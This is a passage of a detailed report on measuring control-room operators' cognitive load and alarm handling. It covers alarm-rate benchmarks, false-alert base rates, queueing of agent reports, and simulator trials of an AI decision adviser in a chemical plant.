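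An overall score averages across these supplies and can hide one that is nearly exhausted. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in experiments at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, which uses a reactor simulator at the University of Central Florida. In one experiment, 30 expert operators dealt with a simulated loss of power to the plant's safety systems. Their average raw NASA-TLX score was only 27.9, but they rated the demand on spatial attention at 77.0 on another questionnaire that covers separate mental processes. Lin and colleagues concluded that the low NASA-TLX ratings did not fully capture the task's demands.

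People also change how they work when they get busy. They may put in more effort to keep up their performance, in which case the extra load shows up in a questionnaire but not in performance measures. They may instead drop less important tasks to keep their effort the same, and then the load shows up in performance measures but not in the questionnaire.

Watkins and colleagues provide the clearest example of disagreement. They had 45 students carry out a 25-step emergency procedure with automation that was right about 90% of the time. In one run the automation waited for approval at each step, and in the other it went ahead unless the student stopped it. The students also watched twelve gauges as a secondary task. The researchers expected automatic progress to lower the load:

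| Measure | Result when the automation went ahead by itself | What it suggests about load |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, overall | 25.4 against 22.2, not significant | No clear difference |
| NASA-TLX, temporal demand | 28.1 against 19.1 | Higher |
| ISA rating during the task | Higher on average | Higher |
| Average reaction time, all tasks | 7.3 seconds against 8.8 | Lower |
| Reaction time to the gauges | Slightly faster, not significant | No clear difference |
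| EEG theta activity | Larger increase from rest | Higher |
| Heart-rate variability | Smaller increase from rest | Higher |
| Blood oxygen at the forehead | No significant difference | No clear difference |

The more independent automation lightened the work if judged only by time, but made it heavier if judged only by the ISA ratings. It probably saved time but made people feel hurried, perhaps because they had to keep up with it.

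The results for the bodily signals are less solid than they look. Heart-rate variability was above its resting level in both runs, although load should push it below. Theta activity rose by an average of 705% in one analysis, with a standard error of 234 percentage points. Figures that large may well be due to a few people or a lot of movement. The researchers acknowledge that the students had to move, change posture and talk, and that this may have affected the EEG. The EEG results by type of task were also inconsistent. When students were watching an instrument for changes, theta and beta suggested less load than in other tasks, while alpha suggested more. This experiment found no rise in blood oxygen during these tasks, although the report's closing discussion describes it as consistently higher.

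Bodily signals can still add information. In an earlier experiment at the facility, EEG and heart data showed that novices using touchscreens found it harder to operate a control than to check one, a difference that didn't appear in their questionnaires. Watkins and colleagues recommend using several measures together. This is good advice if researchers decide beforehand what each measure is for, because with eight results to choose from, they can find one that favours almost any product.

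### Measuring on a live shift

Cognitive load is harder to measure in a working control room. Afzal and colleagues, who recorded the Australian grid operators' cyberattack training, also measured two operators on live shifts in Brisbane, one with less than a year's experience and the other with nearly 30 years'. Both wore electrodes on both wrists, and one also wore eye-tracking glasses. After each session, the operators filled in the Workload Profile, a questionnaire with eight scales from 0 to 100, including visual processing and speech. The score is the average of the scales a person fills in, so leaving "speech" blank gives a higher score than writing 0.

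Both operators rated ordinary work as demanding. The newer operator rated the two afternoons of normal operation at 80 each, and the experienced one rated them at 69 and 65, though nothing unexpected happened on either day. In two of the three training exercises, the newer operator had rated the routine opening phase at 7 and 10.

The eight- to elevenfold difference in ratings probably overstates how much more demanding the same sort of work was on a live shift. Live work carries real consequences, which may explain some of the difference. But people probably also rate load by comparison with whatever else is on the form. In training, operators rated each phase separately after the session, so they rated the quiet opening alongside a bushfire. They gave a live afternoon a single rating, with no other phase to compare it with.

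The sensors were also unreliable. Wrist electrodes were less intrusive than chest electrodes, but the wrists rubbed against the desk and the researchers had to discard some of the data. They couldn't stop a live shift or an official training session to fix a device. In the cyberattack exercise, the newer operator's heart recording was too noisy to use. The more experienced trainee reported more load after the attack was discovered, but the heart data suggested slightly less stress.

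Even the remaining heart data are hard to interpret. Afzal and colleagues say they calculated RMSSD, but the published values are roughly 0.6 to 0.9, with no unit. If the unit is seconds, they are about ten times the values Fallahi found and look more like the average time between heartbeats.

The eye tracking was more useful, perhaps because it needed less interpretation. Before the attack was discovered, the experienced trainee spent about half the time looking at the screen with the market application. Afterwards, their gaze spread across several screens. A designer can use this to see which information people had to gather from different places, although it doesn't give a load score.

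### What still works during an attack

In a real security event, the most dependable record is probably the log of when the operator opened a display, acknowledged an alarm, picked up the telephone or approved an action. Collecting it takes none of the operator's attention, but it can't be used to tell a busy operator from a slow one. An intruder may also have altered the logs, so recordings from a separate telephone system are worth keeping.

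A questionnaire straight after the event is the next best option, but it depends on memory. People tend to remember the worst ten minutes of a four-hour event, or judge the whole event by how it ended. Dividing the event into phases and showing operators the log as a reminder should help. A spoken ISA rating every few minutes is tolerable in a simulator, but nobody should ask operators for one during a real attack.

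SAGAT belongs in the simulator, and preferably in separate runs from those that measure reaction times, because the pauses would distort the timings.

Bodily sensors are the weakest option for measuring cognitive load during security events, even when the signal is clean. Operators move, talk and turn between bright and dark screens more in an emergency than at any other time, so interference grows just when the measurement matters. A change in pulse might indicate load on a quiet shift, but during an attack it could just as easily indicate fear, whether or not the operator has much to do.

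### Why there is no agreed score for overload

The NRC's guidance for reviewing control rooms sets the goal of "acceptable workload levels", with as little operator overload and underload as possible, but no general score seems to mark where either begins.

Workload scores don't transfer well enough between settings to support a common limit for overload. On raw NASA-TLX, Lin's expert operators averaged 27.9 while handling a simulated nuclear emergency, and Fallahi's operators averaged 46.9 in periods they considered easy. Under a limit of 45, Fallahi's group would have counted as overloaded in those easy periods, and Lin's would have been well below the limit during the emergency. Heart and EEG readings differ so much between people that researchers report them as changes from each person's resting level, which almost rules out a common limit.

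According to multiple resource theory, people have several supplies of attention. If so, an operator can run out of one while their average load stays moderate, and the point of overload will depend on which tasks coincide. Operators also postpone tasks as pressure builds, so there may be no sharp point at which performance fails. Lin and colleagues accept that simple questionnaires can still detect severe overload.

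A control room could still find its own working limit by giving the same operators the same questionnaire across exercises of increasing difficulty and noting the score at which they begin to miss things. The limit would apply only to those operators and that mix of tasks, so the control room would have to repeat the exercises after adding an agent that sends reports.

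## How many alerts and reports can one operator handle?

Process plants have faced a similar question for decades, because every alarm takes an operator's attention away from something else. Three documents set the usual limits. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, and IEC 62682 is the international one. The second edition of IEC 62682 is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). All three documents cover alarms, which normally have a known response, so their figures are only a starting point for security alerts and agents' reports.

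### The alarm benchmarks

The figures below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which combines the three documents for process plants with a centralised control room. Other industries have to adjust the figures.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
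| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or more | Under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. It is usually counted as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. The target of one alarm per ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover before the next alarm.

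The Safety Centre used the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA has since released a comprehensively updated fourth edition, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

### How well the figures are supported

The benchmarks seem to have begun as expert judgement informed by a survey. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes before EEMUA published its guide. Some people in the industry doubted that ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset was the right limit.

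*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an attempt to check EEMUA's limit. Researchers watched videos of operators handling upsets in a simulator, timed each kind of response and estimated that responding to an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier workload research suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, or about one alarm a minute, which agrees with EEMUA's limit. The agreement is encouraging but depends heavily on the 80% rule.

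Reising and Montgomery also collected alarm records from 37 consoles, mostly at North American refineries and chemical plants. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met the target of fewer than one. Twenty-four consoles had at least one flood of more than 100 alarms in ten minutes, a rate at which EEMUA expects operators to give up on the alarm system. Alarm rates across all the companies' consoles were probably higher, since the companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented.

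Experiments give the limit of ten some support. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers handled alarms on a pipeline simulator. Their performance fell sharply between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes, but the experiment tested no rates in between, so their limit could be anywhere in that range. A 2015 journal article with the same title recommended no more than one alarm a minute.

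The volunteers in the first experiment were students. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by two people involved in the research, describes a second experiment in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers faced 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes for an hour. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue built up. The professionals kept pace with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest.

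These operators had no other work, so 30 is an upper bound that a real control room would never reach. When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, the two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms per ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were roughly twice as fast. A trial of a new alerting tool on a quiet simulated shift could therefore miss differences that only appear at higher alarm rates.

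### Longford

On 25 September 1998, explosions at the Longford gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that investigators found the control room operators routinely ignored alarms. The operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day. During one incident they received 8,500, at a rate of 12 a minute, or 120 per ten minutes, which is twelve times the limit.

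On an ordinary day, even if a single operator received all 300 to 400 alarms, that would be only 2.1 to 2.8 per ten minutes, close to the average at Reising and Montgomery's consoles. An operator has time to look at an alarm every four or five minutes. But the average rate doesn't measure how many alarms are useful, and the Longford operators had probably learned that most of theirs weren't worth looking at.

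### Why most alerts are false

This problem is worse for security alerts because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 events, such as logins and commands, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. It catches 95% of the 100 hostile events, which gives 95 real alerts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless events, adding 4,995 false alerts. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or 1.9%, are real.

| Hostile events | Harmless events wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
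|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

Reducing false positives would help the operator far more than catching every attack. If the system wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, raising detection from 95% to 100% increases the share of alerts that are real from 1.9% to only 2.0%. Keeping detection at 95% and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless events raises that share to about 49%.

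The last row shows that test results can overstate how reliable a detector's alerts will be at the plant. If attacks are ten times rarer there than in the test, the share of alerts that are correct falls from half to one in eleven or twelve. Most control rooms have no attack on most nights, so their share may be even lower.

### How long a report waits

Even true reports take time to read. If 12 reports arrive in an hour and each takes 4 minutes, the operator is busy for 48 minutes, or 80% of the time. The remaining 12 minutes may make this load look manageable.

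The simplest queue model assumes that reports arrive at random, that reading times vary at random, and that one person deals with the reports in order. The average wait before the operator opens a report is the average reading time multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of time the operator is busy. If the average reading time is 4 minutes and the operator is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 16 minutes.

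| Reports per hour, 4 minutes each | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 24 | All the time | No stable average: 9 more reports pile up every hour |

Reports wait even though the operator has spare time, because several can arrive together and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them. If 12 reports arrive an hour, the night operator at the waterworks would on average open the 02:17 report at 02:33 and finish it at 02:37, three minutes before the pumps have to stop.

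The wait is very sensitive to reading time. If the same 12 reports took 3 minutes each, the average wait would fall from 16 minutes to 4.5. The wait also depends on how much reading times vary. If nine reports in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22, the average reading time would still be 4 minutes, but the average wait would rise to 26 minutes because other reports would queue behind the long ones.

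All this assumes an operator who only reads reports. If running the plant already takes half of the operator's time and 80% is a sensible ceiling on total workload, 18 minutes an hour are left, enough for four four-minute reports. EEMUA's guide treats two alarms per ten minutes, or twelve an hour, as about the limit of a manageable rate. A control room that applied this benchmark to four-minute reports would badly overload its operators.

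### When reports arrive in bursts

Reports arrive in clusters during an attack because one intruder moving through the network can set off a dozen detectors within a minute. If ten four-minute reports arrive together, the average wait is 18 minutes and the last report waits 36, even if nothing else arrives for the rest of the hour. The operator is busy for only two-thirds of that hour, so the average hourly workload would not show these delays.

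The model also assumes a fixed average reading time, but people may hurry as the queue grows, or slow down, as the professional operators did when alarms came faster. Operators also look for serious reports first instead of taking them in order, and they may abandon the queue altogether if they stop believing the reports. The queue model is therefore useful for ruling out a design that couldn't cope even on a steady night, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen in an attack.

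An intruder can also cause a burst of alerts on purpose, setting off many harmless ones to hide the one that matters. In estimating a submarine crew's load, Conklin and colleagues leave out some signals, such as how often the displays change, partly because an adversary might influence them.

### Alert volumes in security operations centres

Vendors supply many of the figures on how many alerts analysts receive. Conklin and colleagues quote a 2023 report from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection products, giving an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team. The teams could not deal with 67% of these alerts and said 83% were false positives. Vectra has an interest in large numbers, so these figures are rough at best.

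These figures are also hard to interpret. If 83% of alerts were false, each team would have about 760 real alerts a day, and those are almost certainly not all attacks. Some respondents probably counted an alert as real if it correctly described what had happened, even if the event was harmless.

The peer-reviewed study *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants attributed most of their false positives to what the study calls benign triggers, where the detector had worked properly but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. The 99% in the title reflects analysts' perceptions of their alerts, not a measured rate, and the sample is too small to establish a typical rate.

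A contractor logging in late at the waterworks would be a benign trigger. Better detection would not remove that alert, because the login is unusual. A person or an agent has to know about the contractor to recognize the alert as harmless.

### Alert fatigue is learned

Alert fatigue is the learned habit of ignoring or dismissing alerts after many false or useless ones. Even a well-rested operator can have it. If only 1.9% of alerts are real, an operator who dismisses alerts unread will be right about 98% of the time, and each uneventful dismissal makes the next one easier. Conklin and colleagues describe this as a rational conclusion from experience that becomes catastrophic when a real attack occurs.

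Laboratory experiments show this learning fairly directly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms of varying reliability while they did another task, and found that most people's response rates roughly matched the share of true alarms. When three in four alarms were false, they ignored most of the alarms. The lowest reliability in such experiments tends to be far above 1.9%, so the results are weak evidence of how often people respond when almost every alarm is false.

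The best evidence from real work comes from hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that they responded more slowly to alarms as the number of useless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours increased. The study was observational, so patients' conditions or a busy shift may explain part of the effect.

Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, controlled the number of alarms in a simulated ward. Fifteen nurses and nursing assistants worked with a monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and another 15 worked with settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11. The adjustment removed seven alarms that required no action and kept all eight that required it.

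| | Default: 18 alarms | Adjusted: 11 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms addressed | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Errors among addressed alarms | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| NASA-TLX score | 57.6 | 52.4 |

Removing useless alarms seems to have lowered the load and the error rate, but its effect on the percentage of alarms addressed is less clear. With the default settings, people addressed about 12 of their 18 alarms. Those 12 could have included all eight that mattered, so the lower percentage may partly reflect people sensibly ignoring the rest. A single short session also can't show a habit forming over months.

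In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton had people search for target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of those they saw, at one alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The rate affected how well they detected the targets, but the proportion did not. This probably doesn't contradict the other studies, because people who have been told to look for targets have little reason to conclude that looking is pointless. Fatigue may have more effect on whether operators choose to look than on how well they search.

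Operators also learn to dismiss particular types of alert. On Conklin's submarine, some warnings never clear because of how the system was installed, so sailors learn to close that type without reading it. They may then miss an intruder who triggers the same type of warning. If the waterworks gets a false alert every time a contractor logs in at night, the alert will look the same when an intruder logs in with the contractor's stolen password.

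### Fewer items, but longer ones

An agent that investigates alerts before anyone sees them can greatly reduce how many reach the operator. The CORTEX agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2% on their test set. If an agent with that rate reviewed the 5,090 alerts from the first detector and passed on 95% of the real ones, the operator would receive about 800 reports, of which 90 would be real. The share of real items would rise from 1.9% to 11%.

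That estimate is probably optimistic, because the events the detector wrongly flagged may be the ones the agent is most likely to misjudge too. Even if the agent filters as well as assumed, adding it raises the number missed of the 100 attacks from 5 to about 10.

Longer reading times can cancel out the benefit of having fewer items. If an operator can dismiss a raw alert in 30 seconds, the original 5,090 take about 42 hours. At 4 minutes each, the 800 reports take about 53 hours, which is a quarter more work despite 84% fewer items. To save time, operators would have to finish each report in less than about 3 minutes 10 seconds. The 30 seconds and 4 minutes are assumptions, but anyone can repeat the calculation with measured times.

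The extra minutes may still be worthwhile, because a report contains evidence that a 30-second glance would miss. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says every alarm should be useful and have a defined response. A report that proposes blocking the laptop comes closer to that standard than an alert about an unusual login. But review takes even longer if the operator has to read a long reasoning trace to check the proposal. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which longer traces predicted harder tasks and longer human review times, so difficult cases are likely to delay the rest of the queue.

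This comparison suits a security operations centre, where analysts already handle the raw alerts. Control room operators mostly don't, because the alerts go to somebody else. They may spend almost no time on alerts before the agent is introduced, so 800 well-written reports would add 53 hours of work. Grouping and ranking the reports, or holding back the less urgent ones, can reduce this work, but operators who come to rely on the agent's selection may stop checking it.

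## Does AI decision support lower load in simulated control rooms?

In a simulated chemical plant, an AI adviser helped people deal with simple faults faster, and they reported less load. Most of that advantage disappeared in an alarm flood, and the people with the adviser may have known less about the state of the plant. These results come from experiments by Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin. Several papers analyse the experiments in different ways, and their interpretations aren't always consistent.

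### Four set-ups and three faults

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. Ninety-two people took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had three screens and 80 possible alarms. The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups:

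| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | All white | Paper | No |
| Coloured | Yellow, orange or red by priority | Paper | No |
| On-screen | Coloured | On screen | No |
| Adviser | Coloured | On screen | Yes |

Each row adds one feature to the row above, so comparing neighbouring groups shows what that feature did. The coloured system seems only to have ranked alarms, though the researchers expected it to filter out the unimportant ones. During the hardest fault, the plain and coloured groups received about the same number of alarms.

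Everyone dealt with the same three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A temperature controller fails and sets off an alarm flood. Manual control doesn't work either, so the operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator can repair the fault.

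### How the adviser works

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain the adviser. It starts from an influence diagram, a network that links possible causes, instrument readings and actions. Experts supply the links, partly from the physical equations of the plant. They also give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. As readings arrive, the diagram updates the probability of each cause and calculates an expected utility for each action:

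The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all causes, of the action's utility if that cause is true multiplied by the probability of that cause.

In an invented example, the tank pressure is falling, and the diagram gives an 80% chance that the controller has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply has. Setting the valve by hand has a utility of 100 if the controller has failed and 0 if the supply has. Switching to the backup has a utility of 60 in the first case and 90 in the second. The expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 for setting the valve and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 for switching, so the adviser recommends setting the valve. If the nitrogen flow then reads zero and the chance of a supply failure rises to 70%, the expected utilities become 30 and 81, and the adviser recommends switching to the backup.

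The real diagram also links each moment to the one before, so the plant's recent history affects the estimate. Because it divides continuous quantities into ranges, it can recommend a range for a valve but not an exact setting. The exact setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which software was trained by trial and error on the plant process, with a penalty for every deviation from the target. If that setting falls outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range.

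A panel on the support screen shows the probable cause and a shortened procedure. A button blinks when the advice changes. The operator clicks it to accept the advice but still makes every adjustment by hand. The panel contains much less to read than a language model's report with a reasoning trace. The researchers treated the advice as optimal and did not test how operators would respond if it was wrong.

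### Lower load, and probably lower awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared the on-screen and adviser groups, 47 people in all, although the group sizes in the paper, 23 and 25, add up to 48. The adviser group reported less load on NASA-TLX, worked faster and followed the procedures more accurately. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged it across the faults, so it is hard to tell how many questionnaire points load dropped by.

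The adviser group also scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. Awareness increased according to the paper's abstract, but decreased according to its results and discussion. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also reports a trade-off in which awareness may fall as people come to depend on the system.

Both awareness measures have problems. One was SART, a self-rating that adds points for the attention a person supplies. People who could solve the fault without concentrating hard would score lower even if they understood it. The other was SPAM, in which researchers question people while they work. Participants without the adviser had to explain which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off. The published list has different questions for the adviser group, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was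 clear. A lower score on different questions is weak evidence of lower awareness.

Eye tracking gives some independent support. People with the adviser looked mainly at its suggestions and at the control they had to adjust, which left less time for the rest of the plant. Abbas and colleagues also found that people with the adviser opened fewer detailed plant displays, but a later analysis of the simulator's logs found no significant difference in how many they opened for any of the three faults.

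### The advantage shrank in the alarm flood

That later analysis, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), covers 87 of the 92 participants. In the two simpler faults, the adviser group reacted and restored the pressure sooner than the on-screen group, and set off fewer alarms. In the second fault, the consequences were also less serious for the adviser group.

Operators reacted faster partly because the adviser can identify a fault before the first alarm, and the researchers measured reaction time from the start of the fault. An earlier alarm without any advice might have helped nearly as much.

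During the flood, the only significant difference between these two groups was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that the adviser group's load rose and its accuracy fell during this fault. The advice may have been part of the reason, because the best way to control the reactor temperature was to keep moving the setting up and down. A person who has to copy each new value by hand while alarms keep arriving can't keep up with those changes, although software can make them easily.

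The log study also used two statistical models to estimate each group's probability of success:

| Fault and model | Plain | Coloured | On-screen | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

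The two models give different results for which group did best in the flood. The Bayesian network, which estimates how the factors depend on one another, ranks coloured alarms with paper procedures first. Logistic regression, which combines the factors in a weighted sum, ranks the adviser first. But the regression seems to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single weight, so its estimate can only rise or only fall from group 1 to group 4. It could hardly have ranked the coloured group first, so the Bayesian network is the better guide to the ranking.

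Even so, the paper's conclusion that simple support beat AI in the flood is too strong. With groups this small, the difference of 21 percentage points between the coloured and adviser groups has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The direct tests showed only that the coloured group made significantly fewer errors than the plain group (p = 0.034, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time).

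Coloured alarms probably helped by showing people where to start. In the second fault, both groups had paper procedures, but the coloured group rated them as more helpful than the plain group did. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people in the plain group followed the wrong procedure because they didn't know which alarm was critical.

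### How people used the advice

The same observations partly explain why correct advice didn't always help. Several participants didn't notice the suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the adviser only when they were running out of time.

The procedures and the adviser covered the same material in different forms, and people who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted. Some then stopped using the adviser. An agent at the waterworks could cause the same problem if its proposed action is a shortened version of the company's own procedure. The operator would have to compare the two before trusting either, which adds work even if they agree.

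During the alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none of them managed it. They could hear the instruction clearly, so better wording probably wouldn't have been enough. The other alarms kept coming in, and participants felt they had to deal with them.

Abbas and colleagues also looked closely at six people in the adviser group. Those with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced relied on the adviser. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one is real, professional operators would use such an adviser less than the students did and gain less from it.

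### Do smaller pupils mean lower load?

People may rate their load lower because they expect a new tool to help, so a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion would be useful. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed bodily signals from 41 of the participants, 20 without AI support and 21 with it:

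| Signal | With AI support | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Smaller | 0.003 |
| Pulse | Lower, not significant | 0.148 |
| Skin temperature | Slightly higher, not significant | 0.633 |
| Skin conductance | No consistent direction, not significant | 0.29 to 0.47 |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues overstate the pupil result when they call it strong evidence of lower cognitive load. The usual concern about testing several outcomes isn't the main reason. The result's p-value of 0.003 is below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, the threshold a cautious researcher would use for four signals.

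The bigger statistical problem is that the analysis seems to treat repeated readings from one person as if they came from different people. Its degrees of freedom imply about 91 pupil readings, but there were only 41 participants. Readings from the same person tend to be alike, so 91 readings from 41 people contain less information than 91 readings from 91 people. If a person's second and third readings added no information, the p-value would be roughly 0.05 and would no longer pass the stricter test. That is the extreme case, so the true p-value is probably between the reported value and 0.05.

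If pupil size tracked load in this experiment, pupils should also have been wider in the alarm flood than in the simple pressure fault, but their size didn't differ significantly between faults (p = 0.768). Pulse did differ, and the paper attributes this to harder faults raising it. But in the paper's data, average pulse was highest during the first and easiest fault for both groups, perhaps because people were nervous at the start.

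Light could also explain the result, since people looked at the adviser's panel a lot and it may have been brighter than the plant displays. The researchers compared each person's pupil size with its size before the first alarm, but that doesn't remove this effect, because people had less reason to look at the panel then.

The effect may also be smaller than it appears. The group averages, which the paper describes as adjusted for starting values, differ by 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. But its statistical table implies an adjusted difference of only about 0.1 millimetres, so some of the gap was probably there before the faults began.

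Load probably fell in the two simpler faults, since the adviser saved people from searching for a procedure and working out a setting. The questionnaires and faster responses are better evidence of this than the pupil measurements. How much load would fall for professional operators is less clear, because they may already know the procedure.

### Predicting errors from the logs

Control rooms already record what their operators click, which is easier than having them wear eye-tracking glasses on every shift. The log study tested whether such records could predict if a person would handle a fault successfully. The Bayesian network was right 89.5% of the time and the logistic regression 86%.

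These figures look less impressive when compared with a simple rule that ignores the operator. Based on the network's own success rates, predicting failure in every alarm flood and success in both other faults would be correct about 82% of the time. The network also missed about 5 of every 23 failures.

Its best predictor was the number of alarms, followed by which fault occurred. But the count covered the whole exercise, and operators who are failing set off more alarms. In the flood, an error was defined as reaching the highest temperature alarm. A system that had to warn a supervisor halfway through the exercise would have less data. Reaction time had no predictive value.

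Adding questionnaire responses to the regression didn't improve its 84% accuracy, although self-rated awareness and load were both significant predictors. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the exercise, so those who had just overheated the simulated reactor were likely to report poor awareness.

Abbas and colleagues report an even higher figure, 95.8%, for predicting failure in the flood from second-by-second logs. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. It often detected trouble well before the end. But they decided which of the model's three states meant failure by comparing the states with the people who had failed, so the result needs checking on new people. The model also predicts failure, which isn't the same as load. An earlier experiment at Halden, described in the log study, used speech, alarms and clicks to classify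 operators' workload. It was right only 61% of the time for crews, or about 72% with a model trained on a single operator.

### Nuclear and air traffic trials

Other trials also suggest that good advice reduces load, but most involve students or narrow tasks. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and co-workers in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. A support system reduced their errors and decision time by 25% each and lowered their mental workload, but choosing a procedure is only the start of dealing with a real event.

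Kang and Lee (2022) report that automation removed 95% of the tasks in the first response to a nuclear emergency. This is a count of tasks, so it could overstate the drop in load if the remaining 5% are the difficult ones.

Air traffic control offers a better test of imperfect advice. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) had 24 people keep simulated aircraft apart without help, with a reliable aid and with an aid that sometimes gave bad advice. The aid improved performance and lowered workload even when it was unreliable, and it didn't reduce situation awareness. People trusted the unreliable aid less but relied on it just as much. The awareness result differs from that of the formaldehyde experiments, perhaps because people using an air traffic aid still look at the aircraft they would watch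 without it.

Professionals may also reject good advice. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) showed 16 air traffic controllers solutions that supposedly came from automation. Some were the controllers' own earlier solutions, disguised. The controllers accepted these more often than a colleague's different solutions but still rejected about a quarter of them. The night operator might therefore still disagree fairly often with an agent that perfectly imitated their judgement, and each disagreement takes time to resolve.

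For power grids, the main published figure on California's outage-review system measures the software's speed, not the reviewers' workload.

### What applies to security events

In all these formaldehyde scenarios, equipment failed but nobody was trying to deceive the operator or the adviser. In the invented example, an intruder who made the nitrogen flow read zero could change the influence diagram's advice from setting the valve to switching supplies, without causing any error in its reasoning. Comparing the diagram with the reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily catch this, because both use readings from the same plant.

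The adviser also had to recognise only a limited list of faults, and its software was trained for each one. An attack may not be on any list, and the best response may be to phone someone or wait, which is hard for an adviser to recommend through valve settings. Speed gains are therefore likely to be smaller for security events, even when the readings are accurate.

The difficulties people had with the advice seem more likely to carry over to security events, because they didn't depend on the cause of the fault. An operator can overlook a suggestion about a hostile command as easily as one about a broken valve, and an agent that revises its verdict every minute will be as hard to follow as a constantly changing temperature setting. Coloured priorities could also help, if the agent can rank events correctly. Ranking an unexplained login would be harder than ranking alarms in the formaldehyde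 plant, where the designers knew in advance which ones mattered.

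## How should an agent's report be written, and when should it reach the operator?

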